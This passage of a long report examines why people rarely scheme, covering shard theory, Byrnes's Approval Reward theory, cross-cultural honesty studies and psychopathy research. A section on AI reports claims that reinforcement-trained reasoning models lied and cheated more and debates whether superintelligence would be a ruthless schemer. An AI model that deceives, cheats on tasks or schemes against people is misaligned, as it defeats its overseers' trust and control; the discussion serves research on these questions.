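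Larger differences between societies appear later. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, gave people in eight very different societies choices such as whether to share rewards equally or keep them all. Adults' choices depended on what others in their society considered right. The researchers also tested whether children would follow a new norm by telling them that a particular choice was right or wrong. Responsiveness to such norms developed in similar ways across the eight societies. It emerged in middle childhood, as did differences in generosity between societies. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) found a comparable pattern among 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, who began to punish other people's selfishness in middle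 childhood.

The variation supports a theory of learned values, but the way children learned fits it less well. A child who shares after hearing that sharing is right has not first been rewarded for sharing. Pope and Turner acknowledged that people also acquire values by imitation and from their culture, and left this for later work. House and colleagues think children have a universal psychology for responding to norms, which sounds more like an inherited mechanism. Shard theory could accommodate this if children find it rewarding to do what others approve of, but it would then need to explain why they find it rewarding.

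*Rethinking Norm Psychology* notes that most societies prohibit killing and assault and encourage sharing and helping, but that they differ widely in how much harm they tolerate, especially to women and outsiders, and in how much help they expect.

They also differ over what to do when honesty conflicts with friendship. Davies's *The Diversity of Norm Psychologies* describes a survey that asked people to imagine riding in a friend's car when the friend, who is speeding, hits a pedestrian. There are no other witnesses, and a false statement under oath might save the friend from serious consequences. More than 90% of people in Canada, Switzerland and the United States said they would refuse to lie, but only about a third did in South Korea, Russia and Venezuela. People might act differently in court than they said they would. Those who would lie for a friend are hardly ruthless. In shard theory's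 terms, loyalty influences their decision more than honesty does, and upbringing probably has a lot to do with which is stronger.

### Learning not to get caught

Parents can reward only what they notice. Nora's father gives her what Byrnes calls a *behaviourist* reward, which depends on her behaviour and its results, not on her thoughts. If he praises her when he believes she is honest and scolds her when he catches her lying, he may teach her to lie only when he won't find out.

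Suppose a successful lie gives Nora a reward of 2 and getting caught gives her −5. When her father is in the room, he catches 60% of her lies, so her average reward for lying is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.2. When he is out, he catches 5%, and the average is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 5 = 1.65. Reward therefore discourages lying while he is there and encourages it while he is away. The average is positive whenever the chance of discovery is below 2 in 7, or about 29%. After years of this, Nora should be very good at judging when it is safe to lie.

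Adults behave as if they have learned more than this. In the private die rolls, they left most of the possible gain unclaimed. One explanation is that children cannot judge precisely how likely they are to be caught, so a dislike of lying learned in risky situations spreads to safe ones. But adults have had decades to learn which situations are safe, and the Danish tax audits showed that they notice the difference in other matters.

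A forum commenter raised a similar objection with Turner, comparing shard theory to training AI systems on human approval, which can reward a system for seeming to do well. Turner replied that reward strengthens the thoughts that actually produced an action. A child wrongly praised for helping may have been thinking about pleasing her mother, not deceiving her, so the praise strengthens her wish to please. The commenter then described a programmer who mentions a possible security flaw, alarms the users, and learns to keep quiet next time. Turner accepted that this encourages deception in that situation, but not that it does so in general.

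He also argued that people are the only known case of a process that produces human values, so if reward learning made people decent, critics should worry less about it. That may be a fair point about AI, but it cannot support shard theory as an explanation of why people are decent, because it assumes that reward learning made them so. Turner's point about thoughts is better, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because a child who wants to please her mother still has a reason to hide what would displease her. Byrnes objected that a reward should depend on doing the right thing for the right reasons, and parents cannot see a child's reasons. In Byrnes's own solution, Approval Reward, the reward comes from inside the child's head.

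### When the corrections stop

Another commenter suspected that people stay cooperative because others keep correcting them, and that someone powerful enough to ignore the corrections would stop cooperating. Turner replied that the reward in a person's brain matters, not the power of the people who prompt it. But learned habits can fade when they are no longer rewarded. For example, a bookkeeper might stay honest through one unsupervised week before retirement but not through twenty years without an audit.

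Evidence from Tanzania suggests that how much people cooperate depends a good deal on whom they are living with at the time. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes work by Smith and colleagues, who followed Hadza hunter-gatherers as they moved between camps and measured how much they contributed to a common pool. Camps continued to differ in generosity even though their members kept changing. If each person's generosity had been fixed, this mixing should have made the camps more alike. People probably adjusted to their neighbours, although they may also have chosen camps that suited them.

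Social correction cannot be enough on its own, however. Byrnes pointed out that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same societies as everyone else and get much the same feedback, yet turn out differently. He thinks inborn differences in reward explain a large part of this difference.

### What would count against it

Pope and Turner argue that shard theory rules some behaviours out. In their example, it predicts that people will not become timid and easy to sell things to when they stand among tall sunflowers, because no ordinary history of reward would build such a shard. A reader objected that sunflowers might make people timid by reminding them of calm places far from work and school. Turner asked how those memories would produce timidity in particular. His question was reasonable, but the exchange shows how easy it is to invent a history of reward to fit almost any behaviour.

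When someone asked for predictions that could prove the theory false, Turner replied that it was best to test its assumptions. If the brain did not learn from reward, the argument would fail. If evolved modules explained most behaviour, shards would probably not be the main explanation for human values. He added that the theory does not rule out large classes of values or actions, because different histories can produce many sets of values. He thought it should not rule them out, since people's values vary so much.

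This makes the theory hard to test against its closest rivals. Byrnes accepts that the brain learns from reward, and so would many people who think inborn sympathy is the main reason humans don't scheme against one another. Evidence for that assumption therefore supports shard theory and its rivals equally. A sharper test would use what had rewarded particular people in the past to predict when they would be dishonest. One reader made a similar prediction, that people who grew up with adults who kept their promises should be more willing to wait for a larger payment.

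Pope and Turner found an experiment on pigeons that seemed to contradict their explanation of why people stick with failing projects. Turner also accepted that two observations about animals count against a version of the theory based purely on learning. Hormonal changes in pregnancy prepare even first-time mothers to care for their young as soon as they give birth, and rats that lack salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. Turner thought built-in mechanisms predicted both results better than learning alone.

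These concessions make the inborn part of the theory more important, but it is also the least developed. A smile detector is a guess, and Pope and Turner admit they do not really understand how the brain comes to penalise something like an embarrassing text message. Byrnes, who agrees with much of their picture of the brain, said he would withhold judgement until somebody specified exactly what the rewards are.

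## Sympathy and approval as built-in rewards

Byrnes later tried to specify those rewards. He argues that people inherit a single drive that makes them care both how others feel and what others think of them. On this account, the bookkeeper leaves the money alone because when she thinks of taking it, she imagines someone she respects finding out, and that feels bad.

### How an inherited drive could respond to learned ideas

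Byrnes uses the term *Learning Subsystem* for the parts of the brain that learn from scratch, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and *Steering Subsystem* for the inherited circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits include the *innate drives*, which make pain bad and make food good when a person is hungry. The Steering Subsystem sends out positive and negative rewards, and through the Learning Subsystem the person comes to want whatever they were thinking about just before a positive reward.

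An inherited social drive faces the same difficulty as an inherited cheater detector. A man is delighted when Jun tells him that Xiu finds him cute, but he had to learn everything he knows about Jun, Xiu and flirting, so genes cannot attach a drive to that knowledge in advance. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes tried to work out how an inherited circuit could still respond to such news.

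He starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. One reacts to the shape and movement of a scuttling spider, and others react to human faces, voices and ways of walking. He proposes that any of the human detectors can switch on a single signal, which means roughly "another person". A learning circuit then learns which thoughts usually accompany the signal, and later switches it on in response to similar thoughts. This is why people get jumpy when they hear there is a spider behind them, and why the signal for another person can come on when they think about a friend in another city.

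The brain also needs a way to tell how the other person feels. Suppose a woman watches her friend Drew lose a game. She feels sad when she loses, so seeing Drew lose activates her own idea of sadness. Byrnes thinks the signal for another person turns her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second, during which the Steering Subsystem treats the sadness as Drew's. If she likes Drew, she then receives a negative reward.

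Byrnes calls the division into two subsystems "rock-solid" in his own mind, but describes the particular social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best.

### Friends, enemies and four rewards

The woman's response to Drew's sadness depends on what Byrnes calls a "friend or enemy" setting. If she regarded Drew as an enemy, his sadness would feel good to her. Her response also depends on whether the other person is thinking about her. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes combines these two conditions into four kinds of reward and attributes them all to one circuit.

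| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You regard them as a friend | *Sympathy Reward*: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | *Approval Reward*: it feels good if they think well of you and bad if they think badly of you |
| You regard them as an enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: their suffering feels good and their happiness feels bad | *Provocation Reward*: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

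One circuit can produce both sympathy and a wish for approval because the two are very similar. A person who sympathises with Ahmed wants him to feel good, and a person who wants his approval wants him to feel good when thinking about them. The circuit responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when Ahmed is probably thinking about them.

Byrnes thinks the friend or enemy setting varies by degrees, but that the response changes in kind when someone goes from friend to enemy or back. He suggests that two groups of cells suppress each other, as with hunger, where one group is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full. The strength of the reward also depends on how important the other person seems. For example, a thirteen-year-old will copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore people of forty. This is why Byrnes usually writes "friends and idols" when he describes whose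 feelings count.

Part of the bookkeeper's h comes from Sympathy Reward. If she likes the owner, she will feel bad when she imagines him working out why the firm has run short of money. But she can avoid that feeling without giving up the scheme, by thinking about something else, telling herself that he is rich enough not to notice, or dwelling on his faults until he seems more like an enemy. Byrnes finds it puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, since looking away would bring quicker relief. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, a trait others admire.

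Sympathy can also lead to deception. Someone who cared only about how others felt might slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks sympathy does push people towards such acts, and that they mostly hold back because of Approval Reward. In a population with strong sympathy but no wish for approval, many people might therefore scheme with good intentions.

### From a real audience to an imagined one

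In the simplest case of Approval Reward, the other person is present. A girl shows her grandmother a drawing, the grandmother smiles, and the girl feels good. But the reward depends on what the girl believes her grandmother feels, so it can also come later. Byrnes gives the example of a person who puzzles over a remark for an hour and feels pleased as soon as they realise it was a compliment.

People can also imagine approval that nobody has expressed. If a man's friends like baggy jeans, he may feel slightly pleased with himself when he puts on a pair at home, because part of his mind is imagining their approval. Byrnes equates this feeling with pride. It is much weaker than the feeling of a real compliment, but it is available at any moment. He guesses that a very sociable person might attend to it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

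His evidence for this habit is partly introspective. When someone he admires compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to read the post again. He eventually concluded that, as he reread it, he was imagining the other person reading each paragraph and liking it.

Byrnes thinks the habit also shapes which of their own desires people identify with. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and find readers dull, she will tend to see the walk as what she really wants and the book as a bad habit. A ruthless consequentialist wants to keep its present desires because that makes them more likely to be fulfilled. The woman has less reason to protect hers, because whether she wants to keep a desire depends mostly on what the people she admires would think of it. If she is tempted to steal, she may likewise treat the temptation as something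 to overcome rather than a goal to pursue.

To plan a false invoice on her last Friday before retirement, the bookkeeper has to think of herself as someone who robs a small firm, and that brings to mind how she would look to her sister or to the colleague who trained her. The thought feels bad immediately, however safe the theft is. In the sum from the first section, this feeling belongs in h, not L, because it doesn't depend on the chance that anyone finds out.

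### Why rewarding good behaviour is not enough

A behaviourist reward function, which ignores thoughts, would not have this effect. Byrnes thinks that if an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, the robot would come to want her to notice. It would face no penalty for breaking the rules out of her sight, and it would have no reason to take pride in keeping them.

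Nora's father cannot see what she is thinking, but her own reward system can respond to it. In the example from the previous section, a lie that he had a 5% chance of catching was worth 1.65 to her on average. Suppose that picturing his disappointment also takes away 0.3 each time, whether or not he learns of the lie. If she pictures it six times while she invents the lie, tells it and sits through dinner, she loses 1.8, and the lie is no longer worth telling.

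Byrnes thinks the inborn reward system reacts to imagined disapproval, which would explain why Nora doesn't learn to ignore a disappointment that never comes. He argues from the fear of spiders. Suppose the reward system punished people only for seeing a spider, and fear of unseen spiders was a learned habit. The habit would fade, since nothing bad happens when the spider is out of sight, and people could cure their fear by closing their eyes. They can't, so he concludes that the reward system also reacts to the thought of a spider. Each such thought then brings a real punishment, which keeps the fear from fading.

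Knowing that one is safe doesn't remove the feeling either. A person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may still be anxious even when certain that it can't get out. Byrnes nevertheless says the effect on secret wrongdoing "might be a very small thumb on the scale", and he expects some people to break norms when they are confident of getting away with it. A small effect could explain why people leave a few dollars unclaimed in a private die roll, but it would take a much stronger one to stop a bookkeeper who could steal a year's salary.

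In an exchange titled *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, a reader suggested that reputation matters in most situations over a long life, and that a behaviourist reward might not teach people this easily. A child who had to learn the value of a good reputation from consequences alone might lose it before learning its value. This could explain why selection did not favour a reward system that switched off whenever cheating was safe. The suggestion resembles Delton and colleagues' argument about strangers who turn out to be neighbours.

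### Becoming a doctor and saving for a car

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain how people carry out long plans, which bears directly on wholesale scheming. An eighteen-year-old who wants to be a doctor in fifteen years signs up for a chemistry class now. She has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned to do this from past rewards for being one. A distant reward also does little to motivate an agent that discounts the future. If she valued a reward 1% less for every week she had to wait, one fifteen years away would be worth about 0.04% of its full value to her today.

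Something must therefore make the chemistry class attractive now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always approval. The student's parents are proud of her, her friends are impressed, and she can picture both reactions while she fills in the form. He says the same of someone who saves for three months to buy a car. In his view, going without restaurant meals is unpleasant, but the saver is rewarded every week because she enjoys telling friends about the plan, or at least imagining telling them.

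If sympathy and approval are built-in rewards, that would explain why large-scale scheming is so much rarer than padding a mileage claim. The padded claim takes one dishonest act and soon brings in money. A bookkeeper who planned to invent a supplier and plant an error on her colleague would need years of work. She would get no praise for it because she could tell nobody, and imagining anyone's reaction would make each step feel worse. The theory also fits what is known about coups, because plotters can get approval from one another.

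However, this explanation probably overstates the role of approval. One reader agreed that saving for a car feels good from the start but doubted that the feeling comes from approval. If thinking alone can be rewarding, the saver can enjoy imagining the drive to the coast, and the future doctor can enjoy imagining a patient who recovers. People also save in secret for things that nobody would applaud, such as a gambling trip. Byrnes allows for exceptions by saying "usually" and "almost always", but a bookkeeper who can enjoy imagining a yacht has a reward that can sustain her through a long fraud.

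### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we judge our own conduct by imagining how it would look to an *impartial spectator*, someone who is well informed and has no stake in the matter. We first learn to do this from other people's reactions, which show us how our conduct looks to them. In time we can imagine the spectator's view without needing those reactions.

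Smith also thought that nature had given people "an original desire to please", but that this wasn't enough to make them good. Someone who wanted only praise would learn to fake virtue and hide vice, much like Byrnes's robot. Smith therefore argued that people also have a natural desire to deserve praise.

Byrnes's theory suggests how the second desire could grow out of the first. People can imagine an audience that knows everything they know, including what a real audience can't see. If the bookkeeper accepts an award for honesty after stealing from the firm, the people in the room applaud, but she may imagine her sister watching and knowing about the invoices. She would have to be honest to win this imagined sister's approval.

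The two theories differ over who is watching. Smith's spectator has no stake in the outcome, and so can correct a person's bias towards themselves and their friends. In Byrnes's theory, the imagined audience is made up of those friends and other people whom the person admires. This audience is less fair, which is unsurprising because Byrnes is trying to explain how nearly everyone judges, whereas Smith was describing how a good person does.

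### Evidence from the brain

Several brain-imaging studies support the idea that approval is rewarding. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people while they gambled for money and while they read what strangers had supposedly said about them. Good opinions increased activity in the striatum, in areas overlapping those that responded to winning money. In a later study of charitable giving, the same team found that people donated more often when others were watching, and that being watched also changed activity in the striatum before they chose.

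These results show that the brain treats praise as a reward, but that reward may be learned rather than inborn. Money also activates the striatum, and people learn to value money because it helps them get other things. They could learn to value approval for the same reason. The striatum also belongs to the learning part of the brain in Byrnes's scheme, whereas his proposed circuit lies in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

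Some evidence also supports the friend or enemy setting. Singer and colleagues (2006) had 32 people play a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who didn't, then scanned the participants' brains while they watched the actors receive painful stimulation. Both men and women showed activity in pain-related areas when the fair player was in pain. In men, this response was much weaker for the unfair player, and activity in a reward-related area rose instead, especially in those who said they wanted revenge. Women did not clearly show this reversal, and Byrnes's theory does not explain why.

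Nobody has found the cells that Byrnes proposes. He admits that the two opposing groups for friends and enemies are "not yet known to science", and guesses that they are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. Shapira says in a 2026 interview, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, that Byrnes has a doctorate in physics and has worked on AI safety since 2021. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes his own work as "armchair hypothesizing" that needs experimental data, especially maps of the connections between brain cells. To look for the signal for another person, he suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing the cells it connects to, and studying them one by one. Such an experiment could prove him wrong, but until someone does it, the case for his theory rests mainly on how well it explains behaviour.

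### How would anyone start punishing?

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people enforce norms as well as follow them. If a man's friends value honesty, he can impress them by criticising a liar. One reader thought this was circular, because criticising a liar impresses people only if they already take it as a sign that the critic values honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody could have learned to read punishment that way, so nobody would start punishing others to win approval.

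Byrnes replied with an explanation in two steps. The first does not depend on norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy, gets angry and enjoys upsetting her. When this happens often enough, everyone learns that people get angry at anyone who does something they dislike.

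In the second step, people use that knowledge to impress others. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, and they both know Ella, who has told a lie. If Carol gets angry at Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty too. Carol expects this and finds the prospect rewarding, so she has a reason to punish Ella even though the lie did her no harm.

This removes the circularity and also explains why people mock strangers over harmless things such as unfashionable jeans. The reader found it plausible but wanted to know how the setting changes between friend and enemy, which Byrnes had said he hadn't worked out in detail. The answer matters because if every clash of interests turned people into enemies, Alice and Beth would enjoy each other's suffering for much of their childhood.

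### Does the theory fit anything?

Another reader objected that a concept that could explain saving for a car could explain almost anything, and asked what Approval Reward predicts that rival theories do not. It does fit the evidence from earlier in this report easily. Abeler and colleagues needed both a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest to explain the die-roll results, and Approval Reward could produce the first through an imagined audience and the second through a real one. People may return fuller wallets more often because an imagined onlooker would think worse of a larger theft, and they may hide cash income from the tax authority because their friends do the same.

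But the theory could have explained the opposite results almost as well. If people had kept the fuller wallets, one could say they had imagined friends admiring their luck. Pictures of watching eyes had no reliable effect on generosity, which seems to count against a theory about imagined observers. A defender could answer that a poster of eyes is neither a friend nor an idol, or that people imagine an audience so often that a poster adds nothing. Byrnes himself says that a rival theory, in which people always want prestige and everything else is a means to it, predicts more or less the same behaviour as his own.

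Researchers can test the theory by first establishing whom a person admires and then measuring what that person does. If the theory is right, someone who learns that an admired friend sees nothing wrong with a certain lie should tell it more readily, even when the friend will never know, while the opinion of someone they despise should have no such effect. Finding that private honesty doesn't depend on such opinions at all would be strong evidence against the theory. House and colleagues found that children changed their choices after hearing that a particular choice was right or wrong. This gives the theory some support, but the children might have changed their choices simply because they believed what they heard.

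### When friends admire cruelty

Both social rewards fail most easily when the other person is outside one's circle. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says sympathy can fail because people don't think about the sufferer at all, see them as unimportant, as an enemy or as less than a person, or wrongly believe they are doing fine. Because sympathy is painful, people have a motive to slip into one of these views, and he thinks this helps explain how slave owners could ignore the suffering of slaves. He says the fear of disapproval can fail in similar ways. The criminologist Donald Cressey, who published interviews with imprisoned embezzlers in 1953, found that they had typically told themselves they were only borrowing the money, an excuse that makes it easier to imagine that others would understand.

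The wish for approval can also make people crueller, because people find it rewarding to do what their friends and idols admire, which Byrnes notes may include ruthlessness. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German reserve police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to kill the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów. The commander told his nearly 500 men that the older ones could decline if they did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward at once. Browning thought many of the others took part partly because they did not want to look weak or leave the dirty work to their comrades. Even some of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, rather than saying that killing was wrong.

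Smith knew that custom could corrupt people's judgement. He observed that the Athenians had allowed parents to abandon newborn babies to die and that even philosophers had defended this. An impartial spectator might have objected to the practice, but most people's imagined audience would have accepted it.

People are often kinder to friends than to outsiders, as Approval Reward predicts, but this partiality limits how much restraint the theory can explain. Approval stops the bookkeeper from robbing the owner only if the people she admires would mind. It may also restrain powerful people less, since they can choose their company, and Byrnes thinks their own wish for approval leads them to surround themselves with flatterers.

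### What Byrnes infers for AI

Byrnes studies social drives mainly to learn how to build an AI that isn't ruthless. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls human social instincts an apparent "existence proof" that a mind can learn from reward without becoming a ruthless power-seeker. An AI might get similar restraint by imitating people or by design.

*Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. A planner without social drives learns only that people who stand there get ice cream, which is useful if it wants some. Most people also get a hint about whether joining the queue is good or embarrassing. A language model, by contrast, is first trained to predict what people write, and it then produces similar text without needing any wish to imitate them. Since the people it copies mostly have Approval Reward, it can reproduce their restraint.

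An AI that learned only through reinforcement (trial and error guided by reward) would have nobody to copy. Byrnes expects such a system to lack Approval Reward unless its designers build it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. Even an AI with Approval Reward might not care whether humans approve of it, because people care about approval only from those who matter to them and, as one reader observed, don't worry about whether birds approve of them.

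Developers now train language models first by imitation and then by reinforcement, often on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer. Byrnes thinks the second stage improves competence but tends to erode the decency models learned by imitating people, because it rewards whatever works. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he cited reports from heavy users that "reasoning" models trained this way lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. The reports fit his view, but they are anecdotal, and faulty training tasks that models could pass by cheating may be partly responsible. He thinks better training could reduce the erosion but doesn't know whether it could stop it entirely.

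Others expect more of the decency to survive. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, notes that a model trained on human writing already has human-like concepts that its motives could form around, whereas the animals shaped by natural selection had no concept of reproductive fitness to aim at. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, was unsure how far this makes a model's motives human. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* summarises and criticises the *persona selection model*, which holds that a model first learns to simulate many kinds of writer and that later training mostly selects one of these characters. If so, reinforcement may adjust a human-like character without replacing it.

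A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* similarly argued that a system could learn to plan as people do and keep human-like goals. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with the task of inventing new sciences. He thinks they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on what gets results, and that the influence of the human writing they were trained on would fade over the centuries. The commenter pointed out that people in the box would also choose ideas by their results, but would keep their social instincts.

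Byrnes (2026) returned to the dispute in June in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*. He described one side as expecting a scheming superintelligence unless somebody finds a new technique to prevent it. He put almost everyone who studies language models on the other side, many of whom worry at least as much about the misuse of AI. He still thought there were good reasons to expect superintelligence to be ruthless by default.

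## People in whom the social drives are weak or different

If sympathy and the wish for approval keep the bookkeeper honest, we would expect a bookkeeper without them to steal. Imagine two women with the same job, the same intelligence and the same chance of getting away with a false invoice, one with an h of 65 and the other with an h of zero. If the invoice has an expected profit of 50 before scruples, we would expect only the second woman to write it. We would also expect her to find the longer plan against the owner and the suspicious colleague attractive.

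Researchers cannot compare groups of people who differ only in the strength of their social drives. People with weak social drives often also differ in impulsiveness and fear, and other people treat them differently from childhood on. Researchers also find many of them in prisons, which leaves out the most successful schemers. The closest available groups are people with psychopathy, people who suffered damage to the front of the brain in infancy, and autistic people, whose social motives seem to differ in another way.

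### Measuring psychopathy

In the 1940s the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley distinguished psychopathy from criminality. In his account, some psychopaths might never commit a crime. He described psychopaths as superficially charming and deceitful people who showed no sign of irrational thinking, felt no remorse or shame, could not love anyone, and failed to follow any life plan.

Robert Hare turned much of this into the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), now the standard measure in prisons. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40. Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did, with separate items for juvenile delinquency, breaches of parole and the variety of a person's offences.

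The checklist is therefore badly suited to finding a master schemer. Eight of its items cover manipulation and lack of feeling, such as lying, conning people and showing no remorse. A careful embezzler with no conscience could get full marks on all eight and still score only 16. To reach the threshold, she would need another 14 points from items such as impulsiveness, early behaviour problems and a criminal record. If people above the threshold plan badly and break the law, that is partly because the checklist gives points for impulsiveness and crime.

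Most other instruments are questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. They estimated the overall prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%, but estimates varied widely with the method and the group.

| Method or group | Estimated share with psychopathy |
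|---|---|
| PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% |
| Community samples | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Staff of particular organisations | 12.9% |
| Men | 7.9% |
| Women | 2.9% |

The figure for organisations comes from only three studies with 668 people. Some of the other differences probably come from where researchers set the threshold. Several counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above a questionnaire's norm as psychopathic. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the people used to set the norm will fall above that threshold, however kind or cruel they are as a group. There may be no natural threshold, since most evidence suggests psychopathy is a matter of degree.

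The PCL-R figure is close to Byrnes's "roughly 1%", though its margin of error runs from 0 to 3.7%. In Hare's reference group of North American prisoners, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women reached the threshold.

### Callous children

Differences in callousness appear early, and genes explain much of them. Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, had teachers rate 3,687 pairs of twins for antisocial behaviour and for *callous-unemotional traits*, such as a lack of guilt or of concern for other people's feelings. They took the 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one twin was very callous and looked at the other twin. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if the second twin is callous much more often in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs,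 genes are probably the reason. They estimated the heritability of extreme callousness at 67%, according to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*.

Among the antisocial children who were also very callous, the heritability of antisocial behaviour was 81% (Viding, 2010), and growing up in the same home had no detectable effect. Among those who were not especially callous, genes and the shared home both had a moderate influence. Some children may misbehave mainly because of their surroundings, and others because hurting people does not bother them much.

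This is about as close as the evidence comes to holding surroundings constant, but it doesn't do so completely. A callous child may provoke harsher treatment from parents and teachers, and in a twin study the effects of that treatment show up as genetic. Callousness also changes with age. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings of 8,958 twin pairs between the ages of 7 and 16. The children's starting level was 76.5% heritable, but later change was only 43.6% heritable. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, prefer to speak of a child's risk of psychopathy, because nobody can be sure how a callous child will turn out.

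### More cheating, but poor planning

People who care less about treating others fairly cheat more. Heck and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies in which 5,002 people could lie for money, in tasks much like the private die roll. People who scored low on honesty-humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, were more likely to lie. This supports the basic prediction without relying on criminal records.

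People high in psychopathy seem poorly suited to long schemes. *The Dark Web of Machiavellianism and Psychopathy* describes them as focused on the present and likely to act without planning. Low intelligence does not seem to be the cause, although *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reports a small negative link between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy.

People with psychopathy may keep doing something that has brought rewards after it stops working. Newman, Patterson and Kosson (1987) gave male prisoners a deck of 100 cards and let them stop at any time. Nine of the first ten cards won money, eight of the next ten did, and so on until the last ten all lost. If a winning card is worth one point and a losing card takes one away, a player is 20 points ahead after 40 cards but finishes the deck 10 points behind. Prisoners with psychopathy played for longer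 and lost more money than the others. When the researchers displayed a record of the results and made everyone wait five seconds after each card, the difference disappeared. The prisoners with psychopathy could evidently understand that they had begun to lose, but they didn't stop to notice. An embezzler with the same habit would continue the fraud after it had become likely to be discovered.

The violence of people with psychopathy, however, is often calculated. Woodworth and Porter (2002) examined the crimes of 125 killers in Canadian prisons. Among those with psychopathy, 93% of the killings mainly served some goal, such as getting money, compared with 48% among the rest. A ruthless consequentialist would also kill only for a purpose. But a killing can have a purpose without much planning, as when a man shoots a shopkeeper for the money in the till. All of the men in the study had also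 been caught.

### Leaders with psychopathic traits

A schemer with more self-control might help run a company. Researchers use the term "successful psychopath" for someone who, in the words of *Working With a Psychopath*, "has avoided maladaptive consequences" such as arrest and has done well in life, for example by keeping a good job. If weak social drives greatly helped people get power, such people should be common among leaders.

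*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.1 weak. If half of a group became leaders, a correlation of that size would mean that about 55% of the more psychopathic half did, compared with 45% of the less psychopathic half. Psychopathic tendencies also had a weak negative correlation with being an effective leader, and a moderate negative correlation with *transformational leadership*, which means inspiring people and helping them to develop. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths.

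Men with these tendencies were a little more likely to become leaders and to get good ratings, while women with them were no more likely to lead and got worse ratings. In a plain-language summary of the work, Landay and Harms add that employees strongly disliked bosses with psychopathic tendencies. They also suggest that a moderate level of these tendencies may be best for a leader, because boldness helps in making hard decisions.

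Boldness and callousness are different traits. Sutton, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, measured boldness, meanness and disinhibition separately in two New Zealand groups, 679 managers who described themselves and 697 employees who described their managers. Fewer than half of each group answered again four weeks later. Boldness predicted better performance and well-being, and bold managers were more likely to put their staff's needs first. Meanness and disinhibition were associated with abusive management and predicted burnout.

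So the useful part of psychopathy may have little to do with a lack of sympathy. Some researchers doubt that boldness belongs to psychopathy at all. In the sum, a bold bookkeeper may have as large an h as anyone, but give less weight to L because exposure doesn't frighten her. She would attempt more schemes than a timid bookkeeper with the same scruples, including some with a poor chance of success.

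Cold manipulators do not seem to do better at work either. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined studies with 43,907 people in all. They found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism were associated with worse job performance, even though skilled deceivers might be expected to fool the supervisors who judge it.

These data could still miss a few schemers who are very good at concealing their callousness. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of dark traits at work, notes that most studies rely on what people say about themselves at one point in time. A ruthless executive could lie on such questionnaires, and her staff might think she was charming. Even so, the studies make it unlikely that callousness is a common route to the top.

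### Does psychopathy pay while it is rare?

If psychopathy were simply a handicap, we might expect selection to have removed most of the genes behind it. In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), the psychologist Linda Mealey argued that these genes persist because cheating can benefit the cheater as long as few people do it. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*.

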